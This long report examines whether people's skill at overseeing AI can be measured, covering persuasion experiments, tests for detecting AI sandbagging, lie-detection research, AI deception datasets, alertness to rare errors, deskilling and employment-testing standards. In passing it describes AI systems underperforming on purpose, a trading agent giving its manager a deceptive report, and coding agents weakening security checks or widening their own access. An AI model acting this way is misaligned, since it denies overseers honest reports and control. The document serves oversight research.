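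Another ten people answered the questions by searching the web without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their standard deviation was 12 points and their scores ranged from 50% to 90%. Two of them beat all 106 of the others. If luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 6 points, the reliability of their scores was about .7. This estimate is rough because it comes from only ten people, and the researchers recruited them separately, so they may have been a more varied group to begin with. Still, it suggests that people differ in how well they investigate a claim, and that showing them an AI's answer first can hide the difference.

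A test should therefore have the AI give wrong answers about half the time, or at least report results separately for its right and wrong answers. The study's published results show how much the 106 participants varied in accuracy but not in discernment, so they can't show whether some of them were consistently better at rejecting GPT-4's mistakes.

### Who gives way?

There is some evidence about who yields to an AI. In their first three experiments, Jones and colleagues gave people a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, and those who scored one standard deviation higher were about 4 percentage points more likely to adopt the AI's answer. The most useful part of the questionnaire measured need for cognition, a liking for effortful thinking. People who scored higher on it yielded less often.

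People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were more accurate and more confident at the start, but they were no better at resisting the AI. This seems to count against the idea that resistance is just domain expertise, though the expertise ratings were self-reported, only 3% of them were "advanced", and the questions were designed to mislead people.

These findings concern how often people gave way to the AI, whether or not it was right. They do not show whether need for cognition goes with better judgement or only with a greater reluctance to change one's mind. Recchia and colleagues measured accuracy instead, and found that it correlated .25 with numeracy and .15 with skill at judging logical arguments. However, neither ability predicted accuracy or discernment in their fuller statistical models.

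None of this shows that discernment is stable, because each participant in Jones and colleagues' experiments had at most three conversations in which the AI disagreed with them. A usable test would have to be far longer. If Hannah took a test with ten right arguments and ten wrong ones, her discernment score of 45 points would have a standard error of about 20 points. Reducing the standard error to 10 points would take 40 arguments of each kind. At three minutes each, those 80 arguments would take four hours. The test would also need additional conversations in which the AI agreed with her, or she would soon learn that it always disagrees.

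Resistance to persuasion can therefore be scored fairly, but no one knows whether the score measures a lasting skill. Researchers could find out by giving a few hundred people such a test twice, with different questions and a different AI the second time.

### An answer key for hidden ability

At the end of their first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked participants why the AI had been wrong. Those given the always-wrong assistant rated honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and instructions to mislead them (5.9) as about equally likely explanations. They knew that its answers were bad but not whether it could have given better ones. Someone looking for sandbagging has to answer the same question with even less evidence.

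An examiner can mark a sandbagging test only with separate evidence of the system's ability. If a candidate says that a system that scored 60% is holding back, the examiner can't tell from that score alone whether the candidate is right.

The examiner therefore has to create the test cases. They might start with a system that reliably scores 90% on a chemistry exam when it has no incentive to underperform, then instruct or train it to score 60%. They would also need a weaker system whose best score is 60%. Candidates would see both and say which one was sandbagging. Without the weaker system, a candidate who suspected every mediocre result would get full marks.

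The answer key is less certain for honest failures than for sandbagging. A past success shows that a system can solve a problem, but a system that has failed might be hiding its ability. For the honest cases, the examiner should therefore choose systems with a known reason for being weak, such as a small model whose training included very little chemistry.

Candidates also need to see the individual answers, and preferably to set further questions, because a total score of 60% looks the same in both cases. The constructed cases may still be unrealistic. A system told to do badly might do so more crudely than one that holds back without being told to, much as planted errors can be cruder than natural ones.

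### What lie detection suggests

Spotting a system that hides its ability resembles spotting a person who lies, which psychologists have studied for decades. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from over 24,000 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths without special aids. Participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, which gives a sensitivity of only about 0.2 and a response bias towards believing people.

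A test could still be useful despite the low average if some people detected lies much better than others. In *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), Bond and DePaulo analysed 247 samples and concluded that people differ little in this ability. After removing the effect of luck, they estimated its standard deviation at less than one percentage point. People differed more in how readily they believed others. Judgments depended more on how believable the speaker was than on who was judging.

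Differences that small are practically impossible to measure. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of one percentage point around an average of 54%, a test would need about 10,000 statements to reach a reliability of .80.

Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman disagree that expert lie detectors are too rare to matter. After testing more than 12,000 people, they reported finding 29 "wizards" who were extremely good at detecting lies. Bond and Uysal (2007) replied in *On Lie Detection "Wizards"* that chance could explain the results. If everyone has a 54% chance of judging each statement correctly, about 15 people in every 1,000 will get at least 16 right on a 20-statement test by luck. O'Sullivan answered that the critics had misrepresented how she and Ekman chose their experts.

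Another objection is that laboratory lies are too trivial to give the liar away. *Police Lie Detection Accuracy* (O'Sullivan, Frank and colleagues, 2009) compared results from 31 groups of police officers and found that officers were more accurate when the liars had a lot at stake. This finding supports a fair criticism of the 54% figure, but it is weaker evidence that some officers are better than others, because high-stakes lies may be easier for everyone to spot. The best way to settle the dispute would be to retest the apparent experts on new liars and see whether they again beat the average by more than chance would predict.

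Even if some people are exceptionally good at detecting lies, they may have no advantage with AI. Much of the case that such people exist depends on their reading signs of emotion in faces and voices, which are absent from written answers. An AI's written answers could also be easier to judge than a stranger's face, because the evaluator can reread them and ask the same question again.

### Judging deceptive messages from AI

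Shi and colleagues collected some of their data by directly testing whether people can detect AI deception. Raters read conversations from Liars' Bench, a collection of AI conversations made for testing lie detectors, and decided whether the AI's last message was deceptive. In one conversation, an AI told a user that an eating disorder was statistically less likely in the user's demographic group, which presumed that the user was male. When the user then asked what it knew about their gender, it replied that it had no information. The official label for that reply is "deceptive".

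Shi and colleagues had 31 people judge these items without AI help. On the 371 items reserved for testing, individuals were right 45.8% of the time, and the majority answer of three raters was right 46.9% of the time. The margin of error for both figures includes 50%, the score expected from random guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better, at 46.6%.

The published results don't establish that people are unable to detect AI deception, because they don't give the proportion of deceptive items. A response bias can push accuracy below 50% when one type of item is common. For example, people with the average hit and false alarm rates from human lie detection would score below 50% on a test where more than 79% of the statements were lies.

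Some of the items do suggest that people are biased towards believing the AI, at least compared with Sonnet. In one group of items, an AI trading agent reported to its manager after receiving an insider tip. Among the honest reports, human raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 31, while Sonnet was right and the humans wrong on only two. Among the deceptive reports, Sonnet correctly identified four that the humans missed, and the humans identified none that Sonnet missed. People were less likely than Sonnet to call a report deceptive, so they did better on the honest reports and worse on the deceptive ones.

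Other raters saw Sonnet's list of suggested answers. When the list included the right answer but Sonnet's undisclosed top choice was wrong, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time. The rationales alone may have swayed them.

People do much better on other material. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports that unassisted individuals were right 77.8% of the time on the deception dataset Hidden Agenda and 73.3% on Web of Lies, each with 60 test items. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 45.8%, because different people took part and the datasets may differ in how easy they are to guess. But a gap of around 30 points suggests that success depends heavily on the deception being judged, much as it depends on the speaker in human lie detection.

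None of these results includes scores for individuals. Shi and colleagues' 31 raters judged an average of about 45 items each, so one person's accuracy would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a few outstanding detectors, if they existed, but not to rank the rest. The items also test whether people recognise a misleading message, which is not quite the same as noticing that a system could have done better work.

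### When people fake a disability

Psychologists who assess brain injuries face a problem closer to sandbagging. Some patients do badly on tests on purpose, for example to win compensation, so the psychologist has to work out whether a low score shows inability or lack of effort.

Clinicians have not always been good at detecting deliberate underperformance. In *Pediatric Malingering* (1988), Faust, Hart and Guilmette asked three children aged 9 to 12 to fake poor results on a full set of neuropsychological tests, with very little guidance on how to do it. Of the 42 neuropsychologists who reviewed the cases, 93% diagnosed an abnormality and none detected the faking. The study included only three fakers, and clinicians might do better if they met the child or had a reason to suspect faking. The cases would have been useless as a test of detection skill, because all the clinicians scored zero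 and so could not be ranked.

Forced-choice tests take a different approach. The patient sees a picture, for example, and later has to say which of two pictures it was. A patient with no memory at all would get about half right by guessing. Someone who gets far fewer than half right must usually know the right answers in order to avoid them. In 50 questions, the probability of getting 15 or fewer right by guessing is

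P = [C(50, 0) + C(50, 1) + … + C(50, 15)] ÷ 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.003

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k questions right. Only about one guesser in 300 would do so badly.

A score that low is strong evidence of faking, but few fakers score so badly. A person who gets 20 right could easily be guessing, since about 10% of guessers score 20 or lower. Later tests therefore compare patients with people who have real impairments. On the Test of Memory Malingering, which also has 50 two-choice questions, the usual cut-off is 45, because most people with genuine memory problems still score at least that well. This cut-off catches many more fakers, but researchers had to measure how honest patients perform before they could set it.

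The same reasoning works for an AI that answers two-choice questions, as long as the wrong answers aren't tempting. When 90 students tried out Jones and colleagues' questions, only 19% of answers to one question were correct, although nobody had asked the students to fail. An honest system could also score far below 50% if it shared a common misconception or misunderstood which letter went with which answer. A cut-off above 50% would require norms from systems known to be weak, and those norms go out of date as new models appear.

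### The person's skill or the tool's

An evaluator who uses a forced-choice test detects faking by arithmetic, so two evaluators who give the same system the same 50 questions should reach the same conclusion, regardless of how good either is at spotting deception. This is good for safety, but it leaves less for a test of individual skill to measure.

Someone still has to suspect that a result is too low, choose suitable questions and rule out innocent explanations such as a misread instruction. They also have to notice when a tool is addressing the wrong question. Xu and colleagues had an AI divide deception tasks into smaller parts and ask people for help with the ones it was unsure of. This did not improve people's accuracy on about ten difficult items from each dataset, probably because the AI asked about the topic of the conversation rather than whether the speaker was being deceptive.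 An evaluator who noticed this could have ignored the AI's questions and read the conversation.

An examiner can separate the person's contribution from the tool's by first recording what the tool scores under a fixed rule. Suppose 20 of 40 systems are sandbagging, and the tool classifies 32 of the 40 correctly. A candidate who always follows the tool will also score 32, so the tool sets a floor, as a live AI does when candidates can copy its work. Another candidate might correct six of the tool's eight mistakes but wrongly overrule it on six other systems, and would also score 32. The second candidate's skill shows only in how well they tell the tool's correct verdicts from its incorrect ones, which is the same ability that a persuasion test measures.

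Which version of the test to use depends on the job. An unaided test suits people who read an AI's work with no chance to run further checks, though most candidates will score close to chance if the results are like those for lie detection. For evaluators who will have tools, it makes more sense to provide the same tools in the test and let candidates choose which to use. A developer that already runs forced-choice checks on every model has little need for someone who can sense that a model is sandbagging, but it does need someone who can tell when the checks no longer suit the model.

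## Does a test score predict how well someone oversees AI at work?

Psychologists distinguish *maximum performance*, which is what people do when they are trying their hardest, from *typical performance*, which is what they do day to day. A test mostly measures maximum performance. Radiologists who take an oversight test, for example, know that somebody is scoring them, that some of the reports contain errors and that the test will be over within hours. They know none of these things in their ordinary work, where patients depend on their typical performance.

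### What people can do and what they do

*Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) summarises the conditions that Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli set out in 1988 for maximum performance at work. People must know that someone is evaluating them, they must be told to try hard, and the evaluation must be short enough for them to stay focused. Nearly everyone then makes an effort, so the remaining differences between people mainly reflect ability. In ordinary work, people also differ in how much effort they choose to make.

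Sackett and colleagues compared supermarket cashiers' typical and maximum speed in *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance*. The tills recorded the cashiers' normal scanning speed. To measure maximum speed, the researchers asked them to process standard trolleys of 25 items as quickly and accurately as they could. The two measures correlated only .14 among new hires and .32 among current employees, so even among current employees they shared only about a tenth of their variation.

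A meta-analysis of later studies, *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012), puts the correlation at .42. The figure varied with the complexity of the task, the type of measure and the setting of the study, so it could be higher or lower for oversight. But suppose that it holds, that a test measures maximum performance with a reliability of .80, and that the hospital's count of errors caught at work has a reliability of .60. The correlation between the test and the count would be

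.42 × √(.80 × .60) ≈ .29

The test would measure what it was designed to measure but would leave more than 90% of the variation in the count unexplained.

Motivation probably accounts for part of the gap. Klehe and Latham had 167 business students rate one another's teamwork, using the same questions for ordinary weeks and for a five-day period of maximum performance. Tests of knowledge and skill predicted teamwork in both periods, but interviews about what students had chosen to do in the past and would do in future predicted it only in ordinary weeks. Only 79 students gave interviews, and teamwork is not much like checking reports. Searching for information is closer. In Klehe and Anderson's *Working Hard and Working Smart*, 138 people put more effort into an internet search task under maximum conditions.

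People may therefore be more motivated during an oversight test than at work. To measure typical performance, an employer has to watch them for longer and preferably not tell them which cases are being scored.

### Errors are rarer at work than in a test

Planting errors keeps a test short, but it also makes errors more common than they are on the job, which affects the share of errors people miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. If overseers behaved the same way, a hospital that tested them with errors in half the cases would expect them to miss 70 of every 1,000 errors at work, but they would miss 300 if one case in a hundred contained an error.

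People who rarely find anything seem to stop looking sooner and to want more evidence before they report a target, which is largely a change in response bias. Some misses are also motor errors. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), people who could correct their last response missed far fewer rare targets. An undo button might therefore reduce misses in simple tasks.

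The effect of rarity doesn't seem to disappear with expertise. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added known cases to the normal workload of a breast screening service. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but only 12% when they read the same cases in a laboratory session where half of the cases showed cancer. The laboratory readers also knew they were in a study, so the comparison combines the effects of rarity and of being tested. This hardly matters to an employer, because an ordinary oversight test differs from the job in both respects.

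If everyone missed the same additional share of errors when errors were rarer, a test with many errors would still rank people correctly. But its pass mark would be too low, because someone who caught 90% of the errors in the test might catch only 70% at work. The ranking would also be less accurate if some people stay alert through hundreds of correct reports and others don't, because the second group wouldn't lose focus during a short test full of errors.

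### A wrong grade and a failing AI

Two experiments from 2026 tested how experts handle AI errors, and secondhand accounts oversimplify both. For the first, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work graded 5 out of 10. The work deserved either an 8, so the grade was too harsh, or a 2, so it was too lenient. The teachers could see which of the student's five answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair grade. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had.

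When the original grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were an average of 1.39 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had set the original, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had, a difference of about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% (95% interval: 0.10 to 0.50 points). When the original grade was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

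Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an account from one researcher's university, says the AI label substantially reduced "the likelihood of correction". The paper's summary uses similar language, but the main outcome was how far teachers' grades were from the fair grade, not whether they corrected the grade. A wider average gap could mean that more teachers left the 5 unchanged, or that the same number changed it by less.

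The amount of error that remained after review may matter more than the effect of the label. A teacher who accepted the 5 would have been 3 points off. On average, nearly half of a harsh error remained when it came from a colleague, and slightly more than half when it came from an AI. Teachers left this much error even though someone had already marked every answer right or wrong.

Monash Business School also reports that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. In the paper, the label had a statistically significant effect in those groups but not among older, less educated or less confident teachers. The evidence for a difference is limited because the groups may not differ significantly from each other, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution about some of these comparisons. Each teacher graded only one exercise,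 so the study can't show whether any teacher consistently corrects errors.

In the second experiment, from *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI that became less accurate. The paper describes them as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

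Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants must still have rejected more than half of them. But half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and these unaided classifications did not get significantly worse over the session. The AI's wrong answers were therefore leading people to abandon correct ones. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

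Making people commit to an answer first is a common suggestion for preventing over-reliance, but it didn't help here. In the last block, those who had committed first were right 52% of the time and the others 65%. The picture of each heartbeat in that block also came from a different recording than the sound. Schlicker and colleagues can't say how much of the final result was due to this mismatch and how much to the AI's wrong answers.

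### Is the person the wrong thing to test?

The participants in that experiment did worse because the AI did worse, not because they had lost the ability to recognise a heart murmur. This suggests that an employer should worry about the AI system and the working conditions before it worries about who is doing the checking.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give this objection a theoretical basis. They argue that effective oversight requires the power to change what the system does or what results from it, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. A skilled overseer with a broken stop button lacks the first of these. Even self-control depends partly on the job, since watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles could be so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander.

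Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a similar case about AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves. The user is supposed to judge each step, anticipate its consequences and keep track of the overall plan, but the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. It also asks for permission so often that people start approving requests without paying attention. If a firm responded by testing its staff and replacing the low scorers, the new staff would face just as many requests. The test might even do harm by letting the firm blame individuals for a badly designed job.

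This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't show that everyone oversees AI equally well. Suppose Ines catches 90% of errors and Jonas 80% when they have eight minutes per report, and 70% and 60% when they have three. Changing the time limit makes twice as much difference as changing the person, but Ines is better in both settings, and a test could have identified her. Sterz and colleagues themselves say that individual factors can help or hinder oversight, as can technical design and the environment.

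People may differ most when the AI fails. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The table shows how often the radiologists were right.

| Radiologists | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
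| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions greatly reduced performance in every group, so whether the AI was right mattered more than experience did. But the gap between the most and least experienced groups grew from less than 3 points when the AI was right to about 26 points when it was wrong.

The spread of scores in the heart-sound experiment fits this pattern. With ten recordings per block, luck alone would give scores in the first block a standard deviation of about 12 points, and the actual figure was 11. In the last block, luck alone would give about 16 points, and the actual figure was 25. By a standard formula, the first block had a reliability of about zero and the last block about .7, which is high for ten items. But the score may not reflect skill, because the AI was always wrong in the last block, which gave anyone who distrusted it an advantage, whether or not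 they were good at hearing murmurs.

The study that comes closest to comparing people and settings directly has the same problem of interpretation. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with help from an automated system. Each person worked through 12 scenarios. During training, the system was right 75% or 90% of the time. Afterwards, its reliability either stayed the same or silently fell by 5 or 10 percentage points, and people had to press a button if they thought it had fallen.

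According to the researchers' statistical model, when nothing had changed, a typical person had a 31% chance of wrongly reporting a decline within 100 trials if the system had started at 75%, and a 9% chance if it had started at 90%. With the system that started at 75%, someone one standard deviation readier than average to report a decline had a 75% chance of doing so, and someone one standard deviation less ready had a 6% chance. The difference between these two people was larger than the difference between the two settings.

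These are differences in response bias. The model assumes that everyone is equally sensitive to a real decline, so it can't show whether some people are better at noticing one. The two settings were also fairly similar, and halving the time per screen might have had a much larger effect.

To weigh person against setting properly, researchers would have the same overseers work in every setting, with planted errors, after taking a test. A hospital could vary the time per report and how often the AI is wrong, and change the order from person to person. Each catch rate then splits into parts:

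catch rate = overall average + person + setting + person-by-setting interaction + luck

If much of the variation comes from the person, a test could be useful across many workplaces. If most of it comes from the setting, the hospital should spend its money on improving working conditions. A large interaction between the two would mean different people do best in different settings, perhaps because some work well under time pressure and others stay alert when errors are rare. The hospital would then have to test people under the conditions they will work in.

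This would be a big study. If only 2% of reports contained errors, a test with 36 errors would need 1,800 reports. At forty reports a morning, that would take 45 mornings for one setting. A group of hospitals could complete the study in a year or two, especially if radiologists did the study reports as part of their normal work.

Even without such a study, it's possible to estimate roughly what selection could achieve. Suppose everyday catch rates have a standard deviation of 14 points and a test correlates .38 with them, which is what a typical–maximum correlation of .42 and a test reliability of .80 would imply. Hiring the better-scoring half of applicants would raise the average catch rate by

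.38 × 0.80 × 14 ≈ 4 points

since the better half of a bell curve averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. In the study by Wolfe and colleagues, by comparison, changing how often targets appeared changed the miss rate by 23 points. A hospital that could afford only one improvement should probably start with the working conditions, but 4 points would still be worth having if thousands of patients a year depend on the result.

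### How long would a score stay true?

A test result also describes someone's skill on the day of the test, and the job may change that skill. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when the machine fails. She called this an irony of automation. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". But much of the evidence they review is about critical thinking in general, or comes from developers' own reports that they find it hard to stay engaged.

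The most direct evidence that using AI may erode skill comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Skill loss would produce a drop like this, but the researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of it.

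AI does not cause all loss of skill. *Chest auscultation*, a review of listening to the heart and lungs, notes that doctors were getting worse at it before smart stethoscopes arrived. It also suggests that a competent clinician could improve by comparing their own impression with the AI's interpretation. Some people expect users to learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to keep track of as they happen.

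The effect on a test depends on how evenly people lose skill. If everyone's catch rate falls by 10 points in two years, the ranking remains correct, but some of those who passed would now fail. If some people lose 20 points and others lose none, perhaps because they still read some scans unaided, the ranking goes out of date too. If a test correlates .38 with everyday performance today, and people's true skill today correlates .80 with their skill two years from now, the test would correlate only about .30 with everyday performance in two years. Replacing the AI model could make scores go out of date even sooner.

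Retesting can detect a decline in skill more reliably in a group than in an individual. If a radiologist's true catch rate falls from 80% to 70%, and she takes a test with 36 errors before and after, the standard error of the change is about 10 points, so the hospital couldn't distinguish her decline from bad luck. Across a department of 40 radiologists, the standard error of the average change is about 1.6 points, so the hospital could detect a similar average decline even if it couldn't tell whose skill had fallen. It could then have everyone regularly read scans without the AI, which is one of the measures Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

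### Screeners, controllers and drivers

Other industries already test people for jobs that consist largely of watching for rare problems. Airport security is the closest parallel. Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) developed the *X-Ray Object Recognition Test*, in which candidates look at 256 X-ray images of bags and decide whether each contains a gun or a knife. Nearly everyone knows what these look like, so the test measures how well people cope with odd angles, clutter and overlapping objects rather than their knowledge of weapons. Using so many images makes the scores more reliable. Even if a single image had a reliability of only .05, 256 of them would have a reliability of .93 by the Spearman–Brown formula.

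In a 2006 follow-up, the same researchers reported that screeners hired with the help of the test later detected threats better than screeners hired without it. A test of AI oversight would need a similar result. This result does not prove that the test improved hiring, because people hired at different times may also have had different training or come from a different pool of applicants.

Airports also measure typical performance. Their X-ray machines can insert a fictional threat into the image of a real passenger's bag and record whether the screener reports it, a technique called *threat image projection*. A message then tells the screener that the threat was not real. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) recommended combining data over long periods and using a large, representative library of images, to reduce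 the effects of luck and of differences in difficulty between images.

The German Aerospace Center, which selects pilots and air traffic controllers, has developed tests of how well people monitor automation. Candidates watch a simulated traffic system run automatically and then control it manually, while a camera tracks their eyes. Hasse, Grasshoff and Bruder (2012), in *How to Measure Monitoring Performance of Pilots and Air Traffic Controllers*, linked good performance to looking at the relevant parts of the display at the right time, including shortly before something happened there. This could be useful for AI oversight because the test scores people while the automation is working, so it doesn't need a failure for every data point. But the evidence comes from comparing how people watched and controlled the same simulation. To show that the test predicts performance at work, researchers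 would have to follow the candidates into their jobs.

Driving tests offer the best evidence about real consequences. Learner drivers in Queensland, Australia, take a hazard-perception test, in which they watch filmed traffic and respond when they see a possible collision developing. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a Video-Based Hazard Perception Test Used for Driver Licensing Predict Crash Involvement?*, found that drivers who failed were 25% more likely to crash while driving in the following year than those who passed (95% interval 6% to 48%).

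An effect of that size can look negligible when expressed as a correlation. Suppose a fifth of drivers fail the test, and 5% of them crash within a year, compared with 4% of those who pass. The correlation between failing and crashing is about .02. The test would be nearly useless for predicting whether a particular driver will crash, since 95% of those who fail won't. But if 100,000 people take it each year, the 20,000 who fail will have about 200 more crashes than they would at the 4% rate, so it could be worth giving them more training.

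A licensing authority can detect such a small difference because it has records on thousands of drivers. A hospital with 40 radiologists can't wait for enough disasters to validate its test, so it would have to plant errors in ordinary work, as airports do. At one a day, 36 planted errors would take about seven weeks, and the software would have to remove each one before the report reached a patient. The hospital could then check whether its test predicted who caught the planted errors. Planting them would also make errors slightly more common, which might keep people more alert.

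Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed planted errors as a signal that someone needs a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could later use the data to judge people's performance. Radiologists who knew that their jobs depended on catching the planted errors might learn to look for those and pay less attention to the AI's own errors.

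## What would employment-testing standards require before such a test was used?

Suppose a payments company lets an AI coding agent write most of its software, and wants to hire 20 of 100 applicants to review the agent's changes before they go live. It has an oversight test. Three documents describe what the company should establish before relying on the scores, although US authorities are trying to withdraw one of them.

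The American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes the broadest document, *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing (2014 Edition)*, with the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). A committee is revising it, and in 2026 AERA and NCME were still inviting members to comment on the proposed changes. The second document, *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, applies the same ideas to hiring and promotion. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) issued its current edition in 2018. In a statement on AI, SIOP (2024) confirmed that the Principles also cover new technology-based assessments, so the company can't exempt its test for being novel.

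Neither of these is law. The federal government adopted the third document, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, in 1978. It matters most when a test has *adverse impact*, meaning that it rejects a substantially larger share of one racial, ethnic or sex group than of another. The employer then has to show that the test is related to the job, and the Guidelines explain what evidence is sufficient.

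### Are the Uniform Guidelines still in force?

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop giving priority to cases based on unequal outcomes. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the rest of the government on law, concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The Justice Department said the Guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal results even if they hadn't intended them. In July, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed the Guidelines from the rules for federal hiring, but kept the requirements that tests be job-related and based on sound job analysis.

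The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind them as well. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The commission does not seem to have issued a final rule by early December.

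The company could still be sued if the Guidelines were withdrawn. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability for unequal outcomes comes from Title VII itself. The Justice Department would presume that selection tests are job-related and, according to a commentary on Mondaq, would hold employers liable only for "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness". Former EEOC leaders reply that this conflicts with many years of Supreme Court decisions, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. The Court has also agreed to hear a case on liability for unequal outcomes, which may affect employment law, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*.

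*Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) reports that experts advise employers to keep validating their tests and checking for adverse impact. SIOP (2025) wants agencies to retain the Guidelines or replace them immediately. The dispute affects who might challenge the payments company's test and how hard the test would be to defend, but the company can still use the same methods to find out whether the test works.

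### What does a reviewer of AI-written code do?

The first step is a *job analysis*, a systematic account of what people in the job do and what they need to know. The company would watch its current reviewers and have them rate each task by how often it comes up and how much harm a mistake causes. The tasks might include reading the changed code, deciding which extra tests to run, checking that the agent hasn't given itself unnecessary access, and telling the agent what to fix.

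Reviewers can only describe the defects they have noticed. If nobody has noticed that the agent sometimes weakens a security check, catching that defect won't be on the list of tasks, and the test will leave it out. The company should also study defects that reached customers, and pay a specialist to search a sample of approved changes for defects that reviewers missed.

The analysis should also separate lasting skills from those people can pick up in their first week. The Guidelines advise employers not to select people for skills they would normally learn in a brief orientation, if doing so has an adverse impact. An applicant who has never seen the company's review screen may miss defects for that reason alone, so every applicant should get some practice with it before the scored part begins.

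### A sample of the job or a prediction about it

The company can then choose between two main kinds of evidence. *Content-based* evidence shows that the test is a fair sample of the work. If applicants use the company's tools to review real changes to its software, experienced reviewers can judge whether the sample represents the job. *Criterion-based* evidence shows that people who score higher go on to do the job better.

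Content-based evidence takes fewer resources to gather, but it supports only modest claims. The Guidelines do not accept it as the main support for a test that claims to measure a trait, and they list judgement and common sense as examples. The company could use it to defend a test of "finding defects in changes to payment software", but not a test of "oversight competence". To rank applicants rather than just set a minimum score, it would also need to show that applicants with higher scores tend to do better work.

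Oversight is also hard to test with a faithful sample of the job, because defects are so rare that the sample would contain too few to measure how well someone catches them. The company can plant more defects, but the more it plants, the less the test resembles the job and the more the company needs criterion-based evidence that scores are related to job performance.

### Counting the defects that nobody noticed

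To collect that evidence, the company needs a criterion. Its own records are a bad one because they include only the few missed defects that later caused visible trouble.

Suppose two reviewers each receive 20 defective changes in a year, and one misses 4 while the other misses 10. If a quarter of missed defects are eventually discovered, the records will list an average of 1 miss for the better reviewer and 2.5 for the weaker one. In about 29% of years, the weaker reviewer's record will look at least as good as the better reviewer's.

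More years of records would reduce the effect of luck but not the bias toward obvious defects. Defects that crash the software get noticed, while a security hole may stay hidden until somebody exploits it. A test that predicted recorded failures might therefore predict only who notices obvious defects. Counting the changes that a reviewer sends back would mostly measure response bias, the reviewer's general tendency to approve or reject. Supervisors' ratings have the same weakness as the records because supervisors don't see the hidden misses either, and they may also favor reviewers who approve changes quickly.

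To measure how many defects a reviewer misses, the company could plant defects in her ordinary work, as airports do with fictional threats. The planted defects would have to resemble those the agent produces. This is more practical than auditing a random sample of the changes she approves. If 2% of changes are defective and she misses 30% of those, only about 0.6% of the changes she approves contain a defect. An auditor would have to recheck about 1,600 approvals to find ten misses, and would have to notice defects that she missed.

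Even with a good criterion, the validation study has to be fairly large. Ideally, the company would test all its applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and compare the scores with the share of planted defects each hire catches over the next few months. Nobody judging the work should know the scores, or they may look harder at the work of people who did badly.

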